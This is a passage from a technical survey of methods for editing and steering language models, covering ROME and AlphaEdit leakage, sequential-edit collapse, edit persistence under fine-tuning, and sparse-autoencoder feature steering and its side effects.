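The same overlaps determine the side effects of a weight edit. ROME rewrites the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, W, which turns the activations of the layer's neurons into its output. In work on ROME, a "key" is the list of all these activations at the last token of the subject's name. (Geva and colleagues used "key" for the input pattern of a single neuron.) To change a fact, ROME takes the subject's key k* and searches for an output v* that makes the model give the new answer. It then replaces W with the matrix Ŵ that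 turns k* into exactly v* while changing the outputs for a large sample of other keys as little as possible.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derive the solution:

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(k*ᵀC⁻¹) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Here C is the covariance of the keys, which records which neurons tend to be active together. Multiplying by the key k of any other subject shows what the edit does to that subject:

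Ŵk − Wk = (v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The bracket on the right is the change that the editor intended for k*. The fraction is a single number, so the other subject receives the same change on a smaller scale. If the fraction is 0.05, that subject receives 5 per cent of the intended change.

The factor C⁻¹ gives less weight to activity that most keys share. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the sample contains two keys, (3, 1) and (3, −1). Without C⁻¹, (9 − 1)/(9 + 1), or 80 per cent, of an edit to one key would leak to the other. With C⁻¹, nothing leaks, because C has 18 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator becomes 9/18 − 1/2 = 0. A third key would make some leakage unavoidable, since at most two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other. More generally, a layer cannot hold more leak-free keys than it has neurons.

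A leak of 5 per cent may do no harm, because the right answer usually has some lead over the next most likely one. After 1,000 unrelated edits of equal size, each leaking 5 per cent, the total can be larger than a whole edit. If the changes point in random directions, they partly cancel, and their sum is about

0.05 × √1,000 ≈ 1.6

times as large as one edit. If they all point the same way, the sum is 50 times as large. Hu and colleagues describe the interference as accumulating linearly, which fits the case of a shared direction. Real sequences probably lie between the two. A batch of edits that gives many people French as their native language, for example, would push the outputs in similar directions.

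### Overlap in real models

Hu and colleagues measured this fraction for every pair among 128 subjects in 11 models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 13B. They found some overlap in every layer of every model. The values centre on zero and most lie close to it, but a few are very large. An edit therefore barely changes most other subjects but may change a few almost as much as its target. The pattern appears only after correction by C⁻¹. In Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the uncorrected activations did not tend to be at right angles to each other.

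In the first layer of four models, the overlap between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was above 0.95, and in GPT-J it was 1.00. An edit there that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 also had an overlap of 1.00 in GPT-J. Spelling is a simpler explanation for such pairs than the one Hu and colleagues give, which is a close relationship between the facts. GPT-J's first feed-forward layer processes each token before attention has added any context, so two names that end in the same token have the same key. If so, editing a later layer would avoid these collisions, though Hu and colleagues found more overlap in later layers overall.

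Larger models seem to have less overlap. Within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, overlap values were generally more concentrated around zero in the bigger models. This evidence is partly indirect, because Hu and colleagues summarise the values by kurtosis, which describes the shape of a distribution and would stay the same if every overlap were halved.

### When an edit breaks a structure

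The leakage formula covers one layer and treats facts as separate items. But models also represent related things in patterns, such as a ring for the months of the year. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) tested what an edit does to such a pattern. They trained a two-layer transformer on 2,048 invented entities, placed in three circular orders. The model learned which entity lies one, two, three or four steps away in each direction, and its activations also formed rings. It recalled 94 to 99 per cent of the facts, depending on the circular order.

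They then used ROME to give an entity a false neighbour. When the new neighbour was one step from the true one, accuracy on facts that ROME was meant to preserve fell by about 2 points. It fell by 67 points when the new neighbour was two steps away, and by about 75 at three or four steps. Edits that corrected the model's mistakes also lowered accuracy, by about 22 points on average.

The researchers call the accompanying distortion of the rings "representation shattering". They measured it by comparing the distances between all pairs of entities before (D) and after (D′) the edit:

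R = ‖D′ − D‖ / ‖D‖

R rose from 1.8 for one-step edits to about 27 for four-step edits. Among the correcting edits, R accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in lost accuracy. R is a crude measure because stretching the whole ring evenly would also raise it, without changing the order of anything on the ring. This may be why one-step edits did so little harm at an R of 1.8.

Accuracy fell as much on the two rings that the edit did not contradict as on the edited ring. Some damage to the edited ring was expected, because a false one-step neighbour contradicts what the model has learned about neighbours two, three and four steps away. The effect is probably larger in this small model than in large ones. In Yao and colleagues' comparison, a single ROME edit to GPT-J left about 94 per cent of unrelated answers unchanged.

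Nishi and colleagues also used MEMIT, which can edit many facts at once, to make 36 false edits to Llama 3 8B's information about the months, such as which month comes eight months after January. The further the new answers were from the true ones, the more distorted the model's ring of months became and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test. Researchers who study editing often use deliberately false facts, and these results suggest that the damage depends partly on which ones they choose.

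### Missing propagation and leakage

Cohen and colleagues introduced the RippleEdits benchmark in 2023. It tests whether an edit, such as one that makes Ben the brother of Ana, also updates the facts that follow from it, and whether it changes other facts.

| Test | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | The model names Ana as Ben's sister |
| Reasoning | The model gives Ben's birthplace as the birthplace of Ana's brother |
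| Subject aliasing | The model still names Ben when the question uses Ana's nickname |
| Relation specificity | Ana's own birthplace stays the same |
| Forgetfulness | Ana's other brothers remain her brothers |

The top three tests detect missing propagation and the other two detect leakage.

The ROME formula helps explain both failures. The edit changes the output for Ana's key, but a question about Ben's sister uses Ben's key, so the model's answer about Ben doesn't change if the two keys hardly overlap. The edit can also disturb the answer about Ana's birthplace. GPT-style models process text from left to right, so the activations at "Ana" are the same whether the next words ask about her brother or her birthplace. The whole edit therefore affects both questions, and the birthplace answer stays correct only if the new output v* still encodes her birthplace. Making keys overlap less would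 reduce leakage to other people, but also propagation to them.

In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the two failures separately for five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, 63 per cent of the facts that should have changed did so correctly (propagation), and 65 per cent of the facts that should have stayed the same became wrong (leakage). AlphaEdit, which is designed to protect existing knowledge, had the most leakage, at 71 per cent. GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph to plan edits, had both the most propagation (68 per cent) and the least leakage (54 per cent), so more propagation need not mean more leakage.

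The researchers also found that leakage increased as the keys of neighbouring facts got closer to the edited key. Propagation was best at moderate closeness. It could fall when keys were very close but the facts needed different new answers, since one matrix cannot easily turn nearly identical inputs into very different outputs. These are correlations across edits and do not show that closeness caused the difference.

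### Predicting which facts will change

An editor who knew in advance which facts an edit would disturb could protect them or at least test them. GradSim, which Qin and colleagues proposed in 2024, is meant to predict these facts by comparing gradients. A fact's gradient is the direction of weight change that would most quickly raise the probability of its answer. If two facts' gradients point the same way, an edit to one should affect the other.

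In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) propose CLaRE, a predictor that takes less compute and compares activations instead. For each fact, it takes the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name, in the last layer that causal tracing identifies as important for recall. The predicted disturbance between two facts is the cosine similarity of their vectors.

To compare the methods, they sampled 1,000 pairs of facts for each of three models, edited one fact in each pair and measured how much the model's output scores changed for the other fact. The table gives the rank correlation between the prediction and the observed change, as a range across five editing methods.

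| Model | GradSim | CLaRE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.54–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 |
| GPT-J | 0.63–0.69 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.39–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 |

CLaRE was also 2.7 times as fast and needed only a few kilobytes per fact, whereas GradSim needs as much storage as the model itself. This made it possible to compare all 11,427 facts in a collection with one another. In GPT-J, Kate Winslet's British citizenship had a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts, about 11 per cent of the collection. In one cluster of 1,149 closely connected facts, 88 per cent of the links joined facts about different subjects, so an editor who tests only other facts about the same subject would miss those links.

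The correlations may be lower in ordinary use, because Baser and colleagues chose pairs that cover a wide range of disturbances, which tends to raise a correlation. Most pairs in a random sample would barely affect each other. In a separate analysis of individual layers, they report correlations of only 0.62 to 0.71 for Llama 3. CLaRE also predicts how large a change will be, not whether it is wanted. A high score between Ana and Ben could mean that an edit will propagate correctly or that it will leak.

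### Planning an edit together with its consequences

Huang and colleagues try to reduce both leakage and missing propagation with a method called joint neighbourhood optimisation. Before editing, the method uses logical rules and prompts to list facts that should change with the edit and facts that should not, then chooses the new outputs for all the changing facts together. One penalty discourages very different outputs for facts with similar keys, and another discourages large changes to facts whose keys resemble those of facts that should not change. If the chosen outputs still make the new answers too unlikely, the method does not make the edit.

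The 839 edits to Llama 3 8B were made in batches of ten. The middle column gives the best score from any earlier method on each test, and that method varies between tests.

| Test | Best earlier method | Joint optimisation, no refusals | Joint optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edit itself | 99.2 | 98.9 | 96.2 |
| Logical generalisation | 63.1 | 66.4 | 72.1 |
| Reasoning | 49.3 | 52.5 | 58.2 |
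| Subject aliasing | 68.5 | 67.7 | 73.3 |
| Relation specificity | 58.7 | 66.5 | 72.4 |
| Forgetfulness | 49.7 | 57.2 | 63.8 |

The method rejected 3.7 per cent of the edits, which raised logical generalisation by 5.7 points even though the rejected edits still counted in the score. A rejected edit will rarely pass that test, so the gain must come from the edits the method applied. A few bad edits had apparently worsened the results of many others.

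The method writes many of the consequences of a changed fact into the weights as separate edits, so these scores do not show that the model works out what follows from the change. Huang and colleagues gave the earlier methods the same lists of facts. Of the 200 lists the researchers checked for RippleEdits, 7.5 per cent contained errors or conflicts. Even with these lists, the model failed more than a quarter of the relation-specificity tests.

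### Thousands of edits in a row

Most figures in earlier sections come from single edits. According to Hu and colleagues, ROME and MEMIT make a model unusable after dozens or hundreds of edits in sequence. Each new edit can disturb earlier edits as well as original facts, so the oldest edits degrade most.

AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known attempt to prevent this. It allows only changes to W that have no effect on a set of preserved keys. To do so, it multiplies the planned change Δ by a matrix P that removes every component along those keys. For a preserved key k, Pk is zero, so

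(W + ΔP)k = Wk + ΔPk = Wk

however large Δ is. The permitted directions form what mathematicians call the null space of the preserved keys.

A model knows more facts than a layer has neurons. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, point out that the preserved keys typically extend in every direction, so the true null space contains only zero. AlphaEdit instead uses directions in which the keys are weak, treating values below a threshold such as 0.02 as zero, so every edit leaks slightly into the preserved facts. Over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the leakage from AlphaEdit kept growing and was often greater than that from MEMIT, which makes no guarantee against leakage.

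BetaEdit adds a penalty for this leakage and includes past edits among the protected facts, updating P about every 1,000 edits. Liu, Liu and Li made up to 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, one at a time. The table shows how often the model's top answer was the edited fact's new answer, with MEMIT and AlphaEdit also adapted to account for earlier edits.

| Edits made | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
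| 300 | 99.3% | 97.3% | 96.8% |
| 5,000 | 87.1% | 0% | 89.0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 73.2% |

A test of general ability can miss much of the damage that edits do to nearby facts. With BetaEdit, the model's score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 60.1 after 300 edits to 57.4 after 10,000. But its score on unrelated facts close to the edited ones fell to 10.2 per cent, from 21.8 per cent before any editing.

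Another experiment by Liu and colleagues supports the overlapping-keys explanation. When they edited at the last token of the prompt instead of the last token of the subject, only 54.7 per cent of edits to Llama 3 worked after 300 edits, and none worked after 2,000. Many prompts end in the same word, such as "is", so their keys overlap heavily. The same problem could arise when an editor changes several facts about one person. *BetaEdit* lists this as a limitation, and standard benchmarks largely avoid it by giving each edit a different subject. According to *FedAlphaEdit* (2026), later methods such as EvoEdit go further in updating the null space as edits accumulate.

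### How well does AlphaEdit hold up?

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated the original tests and largely reproduced the published results. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, more than 99 per cent of the edits worked. But specificity fell from 89.5 to 69.0 per cent on CounterFact, a benchmark that replaces true facts with false ones and then asks about closely related subjects. The original study had reported nearly the same fall. Specificity did not fall on another benchmark, zsRE, so how well AlphaEdit seems to protect other facts depends on how close the test questions are to the edit.

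AlphaEdit worked on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Gemma-2 2B, where only 45 per cent of edits worked. Gemma rescales the output of each feed-forward layer before adding it to the residual stream, so the change that reaches the stream may differ from the one AlphaEdit calculated. Edits to Phi-3 also seemed to fail, but the test may not have worked on that model, because it preferred the false answers 46 per cent of the time even before editing, compared with 8 to 22 per cent for the other models.

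Suresh and Hariharan then continued to 10,000 edits. After 5,000, the success rate had fallen to 48 or 49 per cent in all four models they tested, about what choosing at random between the old and new answers would give. Two models stayed at that level, Llama 3 8B partly recovered, and GPT-J returned to 98 per cent. They suggest that GPT-J's recovery may be an artefact. But the earlier collapse could be the artefact instead, because Liu and colleagues, using a stricter test, found that AlphaEdit still worked for 95.9 per cent of edits to GPT-J after 5,000 edits and for 82.6 per cent after 10,000.

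Other measures suggest gradual damage, at least in Llama 3 8B. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by the end of the sequence. After about 5,000 edits, it also became much worse at distinguishing harmful requests, which it should refuse, from harmless ones that sound harmful, even though none of the edits concerned refusals.

### Tests that make edits look better than they are

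How well a model seems to preserve other facts depends on how researchers score it. On the same benchmark, the unedited Llama 3 8B scores 89.5 per cent for specificity in Suresh and Hariharan's tests and about 22 per cent in Liu and colleagues'. Suresh and Hariharan count an answer as right if the model assigns it a higher probability than one particular alternative, while Liu and colleagues require it to be the model's top answer. An edit can therefore change the model's top answer without changing which of two fixed answers is more likely.

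Tests of the edited fact itself often use teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct tokens as it answers. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the model then predicts each token independently. If the new answer has four tokens and the model gets the first one wrong, it can still score 75 per cent by predicting the other three. A user would see an answer that begins with the wrong word and probably continues from it.

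*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the two ways of testing, keeping everything else the same. Every editing method did worse when the model had to write the answer itself, and the weakest methods lost the most. Teacher forcing therefore also understates the difference between good and bad methods.

Generated text may reveal damage that comparing probabilities would miss. Suresh and Hariharan found that models edited with AlphaEdit often wrote incoherent text even when their editing scores matched the published ones. They traced some of the incoherence to a fault in the original code, but the text remained incoherent after they worked around the fault, and they could not determine whether the edits or the software caused this.

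### Do edits survive further training?

Developers often fine-tune a model for a new purpose after editing it. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of training. The table gives the share of successful edits on zsRE after 100 edits. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices while leaving the original weights unchanged.

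| Model | Editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1% | 88.8% | 98.0% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 98.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 80.0% | 58.4% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 97.2% | 67.8% | 18.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 86.0% | 76.3% | 22.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | AlphaEdit | 93.3% | 58.0% | 21.8% |

Full fine-tuning damages edits more than LoRA does on average, but it erased hardly any edits in GPT-J. Someone editing a model therefore cannot tell from results in another model how well the edits will last.

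Fine-tuning with LoRA usually damaged AlphaEdit's edits more than MEMIT's. AlphaEdit protects the original facts by writing new ones along directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. Cheng and colleagues suggest that changing those directions during fine-tuning has little effect on the training examples, so nothing prevents the training from overwriting the edits. They did not test this explanation directly.

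Keeping the edited weights fixed does not guarantee that an edit will last. In Llama 2, 96 of 100 AlphaEdit edits worked before fine-tuning. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned only the layers they had not edited, the number fell to 72. It fell to 66 when they fine-tuned only the edited layers, but was 98 when they fine-tuned all the layers. They think that training fewer layers forces larger changes in each one. An edit also depends on the layers around it. If earlier layers change, the subject may no longer produce the key that the editor used, and if later layers change, they may process the edited output differently.

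The model's original facts survive fine-tuning better than edited ones do. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* found that editing GPT-2 XL reduced the share of original facts that the model recalled from 100 to about 80 per cent. Fine-tuning on four tasks then left that share almost unchanged.

When fine-tuning erases an edit, the old answer does not always return. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, an edit had changed the city where the engraver Laurent Cars worked from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". Developers also cannot rely on fine-tuning to remove malicious edits, because about a fifth of the edits still worked even in the two cases in the table where the fewest survived.

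## Are learned sparse features better handles than neurons?

Neurons and weight matrices are awkward to edit because each one helps encode many facts. If a network stores its features along overlapping directions, editing those directions might work better. Researchers usually look for them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), whose learned features make up its dictionary.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

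An SAE takes an activation vector x from one place in a language model, such as the residual stream halfway through, and tries to reproduce it. Its first part, the encoder, computes how active each feature i is:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

The second part, the decoder, adds up the features' directions, each multiplied by its activity:

x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Training sets the vectors eᵢ and dᵢ and the constants bᵢ and c. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their SAEs to minimise

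loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

averaged over many activations. The first term penalises errors in the copy. The second penalises activity, so that only a few features are active on any one token, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Like a feed-forward neuron, a feature has a key, eᵢ, which is the direction it detects, and a value, dᵢ, which is the direction it writes. The two can differ. The SAE's training loss depends only on how well it reconstructs activations, not on what the language model does with them. Training therefore doesn't guarantee that changing a feature will affect the model's behaviour as the feature's label suggests.

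To steer with a feature, researchers often clamp it, which means holding its activity at a chosen value α. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the usual procedure. They encode x, replace fᵢ(x) with α, decode the result and add back the error x − x̂, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to copy. The other terms cancel, so the edited activation is

x + (α − fᵢ(x))dᵢ

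Setting α to zero removes the feature, and a large α amplifies it. Other researchers add αdᵢ to x instead. The difference matters when the feature is already active. Clamping the feature at 5 strengthens it if its activity is 2 but weakens it if its activity is 8, while adding αdᵢ always pushes x in the same direction.

Without the error term, an edit to one feature would also discard everything the SAE had missed. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so an edit could lose as much as 35 per cent of it. But adding the error back also restores any part of a concept that the SAE missed, so deleting the concept's feature can leave that part in the model.

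### From a small model to Golden Gate Claude

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried the method on a transformer with one layer and 512 feed-forward neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from the layer, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. Its features were generally easier to interpret than the neurons. Some were specific to one kind of text, affected the model's output accordingly and did not correspond to any single neuron.

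About eight months later, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. Many features responded to the same thing in several languages and in images, although the SAEs were trained only on activations from text. In the largest SAE, however, 65 per cent of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million in use.

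One feature in that dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are nearly all on mentions of the bridge, while weaker ones also occur on mentions of other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the feature is active, so the feature's name gives a false sense of security. Both descriptions can be right if weak activations far outnumber strong ones, as they did for the butterfly unit in AlexNet. Deleting the feature removes its weak activations along with its strong ones.

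Anthropic then amplified this feature and let the public talk to the resulting model for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model suggested spending $10 on the toll to drive across the bridge, and its love story was about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic described the intervention as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. It was precise in that it changed one direction and no weights, but its effect on behaviour was not specific, because the bridge came up in replies to most questions, whatever their topic. The demonstration showed that the feature could control the output, much as fixing the sentiment neuron controlled the tone of a review.

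### Off-target effects on social bias

Later that year, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested specificity on 29 features of the same model that seemed related to social bias or politics. Researchers added each feature's direction at strengths from −20 to 20 and gave the model multiple-choice tests. For all 29 features, scores on a broad knowledge test fell little, if at all, at strengths between −5 and 5, but fell sharply beyond that range.

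Within that range, many features had the expected effect. Moving a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50 per cent. It also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, although it did not seem to be active in texts about immigration. A feature for immigration increased those answers by only 3.9 per cent. Similarly, a feature active in discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender-bias score by 10 per cent and its age-bias score by 13 per cent.

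The texts that activated these features were therefore a poor guide to which answers would change most. They were also a poor guide to the direction of the change, since a reader might expect a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" to reduce gender bias. Anthropic notes that the contexts that activate a feature need not match its effect on the output.

Two other features, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, were more useful. Amplifying them tended to reduce scores for all nine kinds of bias tested. At a strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature lowered the age-bias score by 17 per cent and the disability-bias score by 7 per cent without reducing accuracy on the bias test.

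Some of the side effects may come from associations the model had learned rather than from a fault in the dictionary. Views on abortion and immigration often go together in political writing, and in a small comparison Anthropic found that changing the prompt had on-target and off-target effects similar to those of steering. The measurements were also noisy, with ten sampled answers per question. The researchers steered the model both while it read the question and while it answered.

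More recent work on medical uses of LLMs also found features more helpful for detecting a model's problems than for correcting them. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) conclude that SAEs may help identify where a model relies inappropriately on a patient's demographics, but that steering the features does little to reduce the bias in realistic tasks.

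### Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

Someone who wants a model to talk about baseball can also just ask it to. In 2025, Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, a benchmark that compares steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning. Each method has to make a model bring a given concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how fluent it is, how well it follows the instruction and how well it includes the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

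score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, so a method gains nothing by steering the model so strongly that it mentions baseball in broken sentences. Prompting scored highest, and SAE features scored lower than even simple alternatives.

Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that bad labels were partly to blame. AxBench took its feature labels from a public database, where language models had written them from text that activated each feature. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts that users of 11 Stack Exchange forums had tagged with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features whose activity predicted a tag with high precision and recall, then kept the 50 best matches for each forum. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature.

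On several forums, features of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with these labels scored about as well as LoRA, the fine-tuning method that AxBench had tested, but still below prompting. A hundred random features with their public labels scored about as poorly as features had in AxBench. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, perhaps because the tags are simpler concepts, but the gap between steering and prompting on the concept rating nearly closed.

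The result shows that an editor can find some features that steer well, but not that a typical feature steers well or that the dictionary has a good feature for whatever the editor wants to change. The method also needs labelled examples, whereas a main attraction of SAEs was that they did not need them. AxBench tests only whether the concept appears in a good answer, so a method could score well and still change the model's answers about something else. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, and consider it more useful for research than for products.

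### Features that detect and features that act

The scores may instead be poor because researchers were choosing features by what activates them. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which mainly detect a pattern in the text, from output features, which have a recognisable effect on what the model writes.

To distinguish features that reflect the input from those that affect the output, Arad and colleagues find the tokens that each feature's direction would make most likely if it were fed straight into the model's final matrix. A feature gets a high input score if these tokens match the text that activates it, and a high output score if steering with it makes the model produce them. Features rarely scored high on both. Those with high output scores steered the model far better than those with high input scores, which had little effect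 even when they looked relevant to the concept. Leaving out features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective.

Computing the output score involves intervening on the feature, so the score partly measures the effect of an edit. This makes it a better guide than selectivity, but it is closer to a quick trial of the edit than to a prediction. Arad and colleagues tested only residual-stream features in Gemma 2 models, one at a time.

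Jørgensen and Hansen included the output score in their method and found that dropping it made only a modest difference. The two results are compatible if it matters how selectivity is measured. A label based on a feature's top examples can leave out most of what activates the feature. Predicting a tag with high precision and recall across thousands of posts is a much stricter test, and features that pass it seem more likely to affect the output in line with their labels.

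Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) combine both kinds of evidence in a method called Neural FOXP2, which is meant to make Llama 3 8B answer in Hindi or Spanish by default. They measure a feature's selectivity by comparing its activity on matching prompts in the two languages, in units of its variability. They then push the feature slightly and measure how much probability moves from English tokens to tokens of the target language. The feature's rank depends on

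score = selectivity × effect

with negative values of either counted as zero. A feature that detects Hindi but doesn't promote it scores zero, and so does one that promotes Hindi but is equally active in English text.

Saha and colleagues report better Hindi and Spanish performance in translation, question answering, inference and summarisation. But the final intervention changes a group of features in several layers, so the results don't show what any single feature does. The trial push, as they define it, also replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction without adding back the reconstruction error. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from that error rather than from the feature.

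Choosing several good features does not guarantee a good combination. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several ways of ranking features on three tasks and found that adding more top-ranked features did not steadily improve steering with any of them. The researchers also kept the top half of each selection and replaced the rest with features drawn at random from ranks near the cut-off. With 20 features, for example, they would keep the top 10 and draw 10 more from those ranked 10th to 30th. Some of these mixtures worked better than the original 20.

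### Removing knowledge and adding refusals

*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) tested whether editing features could remove knowledge from two small Gemma models, using questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Setting the relevant features to zero was ineffective. The models failed the questions only when the researchers set those features to negative values, much as Yona and colleagues multiplied the activation of Obama's cell by −3.

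Pushing single features this way blocked the answers to some of the questions with few side effects outside biology. Covering more topics required pushing many features at once, and the side effects were then at least as large as those of an existing method that fine-tunes the weights. Zeroing features failed, which suggests that the information was also available elsewhere, perhaps in other features or in the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. A negative push can block an answer without removing that information.

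Intervening only on some inputs can limit the damage, and *Don't Forget It!* (2025) reports that clamping features conditionally works for unlearning. The choice of condition then matters as much as the choice of feature, because harmless questions also trigger the clamp if the condition is too broad, and a reworded question can avoid it if the condition is too narrow.

Side effects can extend to tasks with no obvious connection to the feature. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful requests more often. The steered model also refused more safe requests and did worse on tests of factual recall and reasoning. It refused none of the questions on those tests, so extra refusals cannot explain the lower scores. A weaker clamp does less harm but also changes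 refusals less.

### Predicting side effects before steering

Editors could avoid much of this trial and error if they could predict a feature's side effects from the dictionary. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested such predictions on 300 features in each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Duan added each feature's direction, with a strength of 1, at the last token of short Wikipedia passages. Some passages activated the feature strongly, some activated it barely or not at all, and others were chosen at random.

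Duan measured two things. The first, stability, is how consistently a feature pushes the output in the same direction. If Δ is the change in the model's scores for all possible next tokens in one passage, and M is the average of these changes over all passages, then

stability = average of |cos(Δ, M)|

A stability of 1 means that the change always lies along the same line. The second measure, collateral spread, counts how many features in a later layer change by more than 0.05, and divides by the size of the change in the output:

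collateral = (average number of later features changed) / (average length of Δ)

The division is there because a stronger push would otherwise look worse just for having a larger effect.

As predictors, Duan used properties that need no intervention. One is crowding, the average absolute cosine between a feature's direction and those of its nearest neighbours in the dictionary. There is a simple reason to expect crowding to matter. For a small push of strength α along direction d, a later feature that is most sensitive to direction g changes by about

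α(g·d)

If d is close to the directions of many other features, it probably also has a sizeable component along many of the directions that later features respond to. Other predictors were how often the feature is active, which features are active with it, the lengths of its encoder and decoder vectors, and its direct effect on next-token scores.

The best single predictor varied between models. The table gives rank correlations. "Side effects" here means the number of later features changed, before division.

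| Model | Best single predictor | What it predicts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Crowding | More side effects | 0.47 |
| Pythia-70M | Direct effect on token scores | More side effects | 0.39 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Length of encoder vector | More stability | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct effect on token scores | More side effects | 0.46 |

In Llama, part of the correlation probably reflects differences in the size of the edits. The directions in its dictionary differ in length, so adding each one once makes a larger edit for some features than for others. The direct effect on token scores also correlated strongly with the size of the change in the output (0.67).

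Combining the predictors worked better. A regression that left out how strongly the features are normally active predicted the number of later features changed with a correlation of 0.56 in GPT-2, 0.61 in Pythia, 0.38 in Gemma and 0.63 in Llama. How often a feature is active predicted almost nothing by itself, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.14. Steering a rarely active feature, as a highly selective one must be, may therefore still change many later features.

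Duan then used the predictions to choose from features left out of the regression, and tested the chosen features on new passages. For each model, the table compares 25 to 32 features predicted to be clean with the same number predicted to be messy. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral, clean | Collateral, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
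| GPT-2 small | 0.61* | 0.54 | 3.49* | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88* | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.43* | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21* | 0.28 |

GPT-2 was the only model in which both measures improved, and its result for collateral was not significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. Choosing clean features reduced collateral by about a quarter in Llama but by only 4 per cent in Gemma. When Duan repeated the Llama experiment with a dictionary four times as large, the regression still predicted side effects, but choosing features by its predictions improved only stability. An editor would therefore have to refit the regression for each model and dictionary, using features whose side effects are already known.

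The low stability in the two larger models may matter more than the difference between clean and messy features. A cosine of 0.22 corresponds to an angle of about 77 degrees, so the same push changed the output in very different directions in different passages. In Gemma and Llama, even the features the regression picked as clean had effects that were far from consistent.

All these pushes were also weak. Duan used a strength of 1, while Jørgensen and Hansen tried clamp values from 100 to 575 to make a larger Gemma model write about a topic. The approximation α(g·d) holds only for small changes, so the predictions might not extend to pushes strong enough to be useful. When Duan doubled the strength to 2 in GPT-2, the difference in stability persisted, but the difference in collateral was no longer significant.

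### Splitting and absorption

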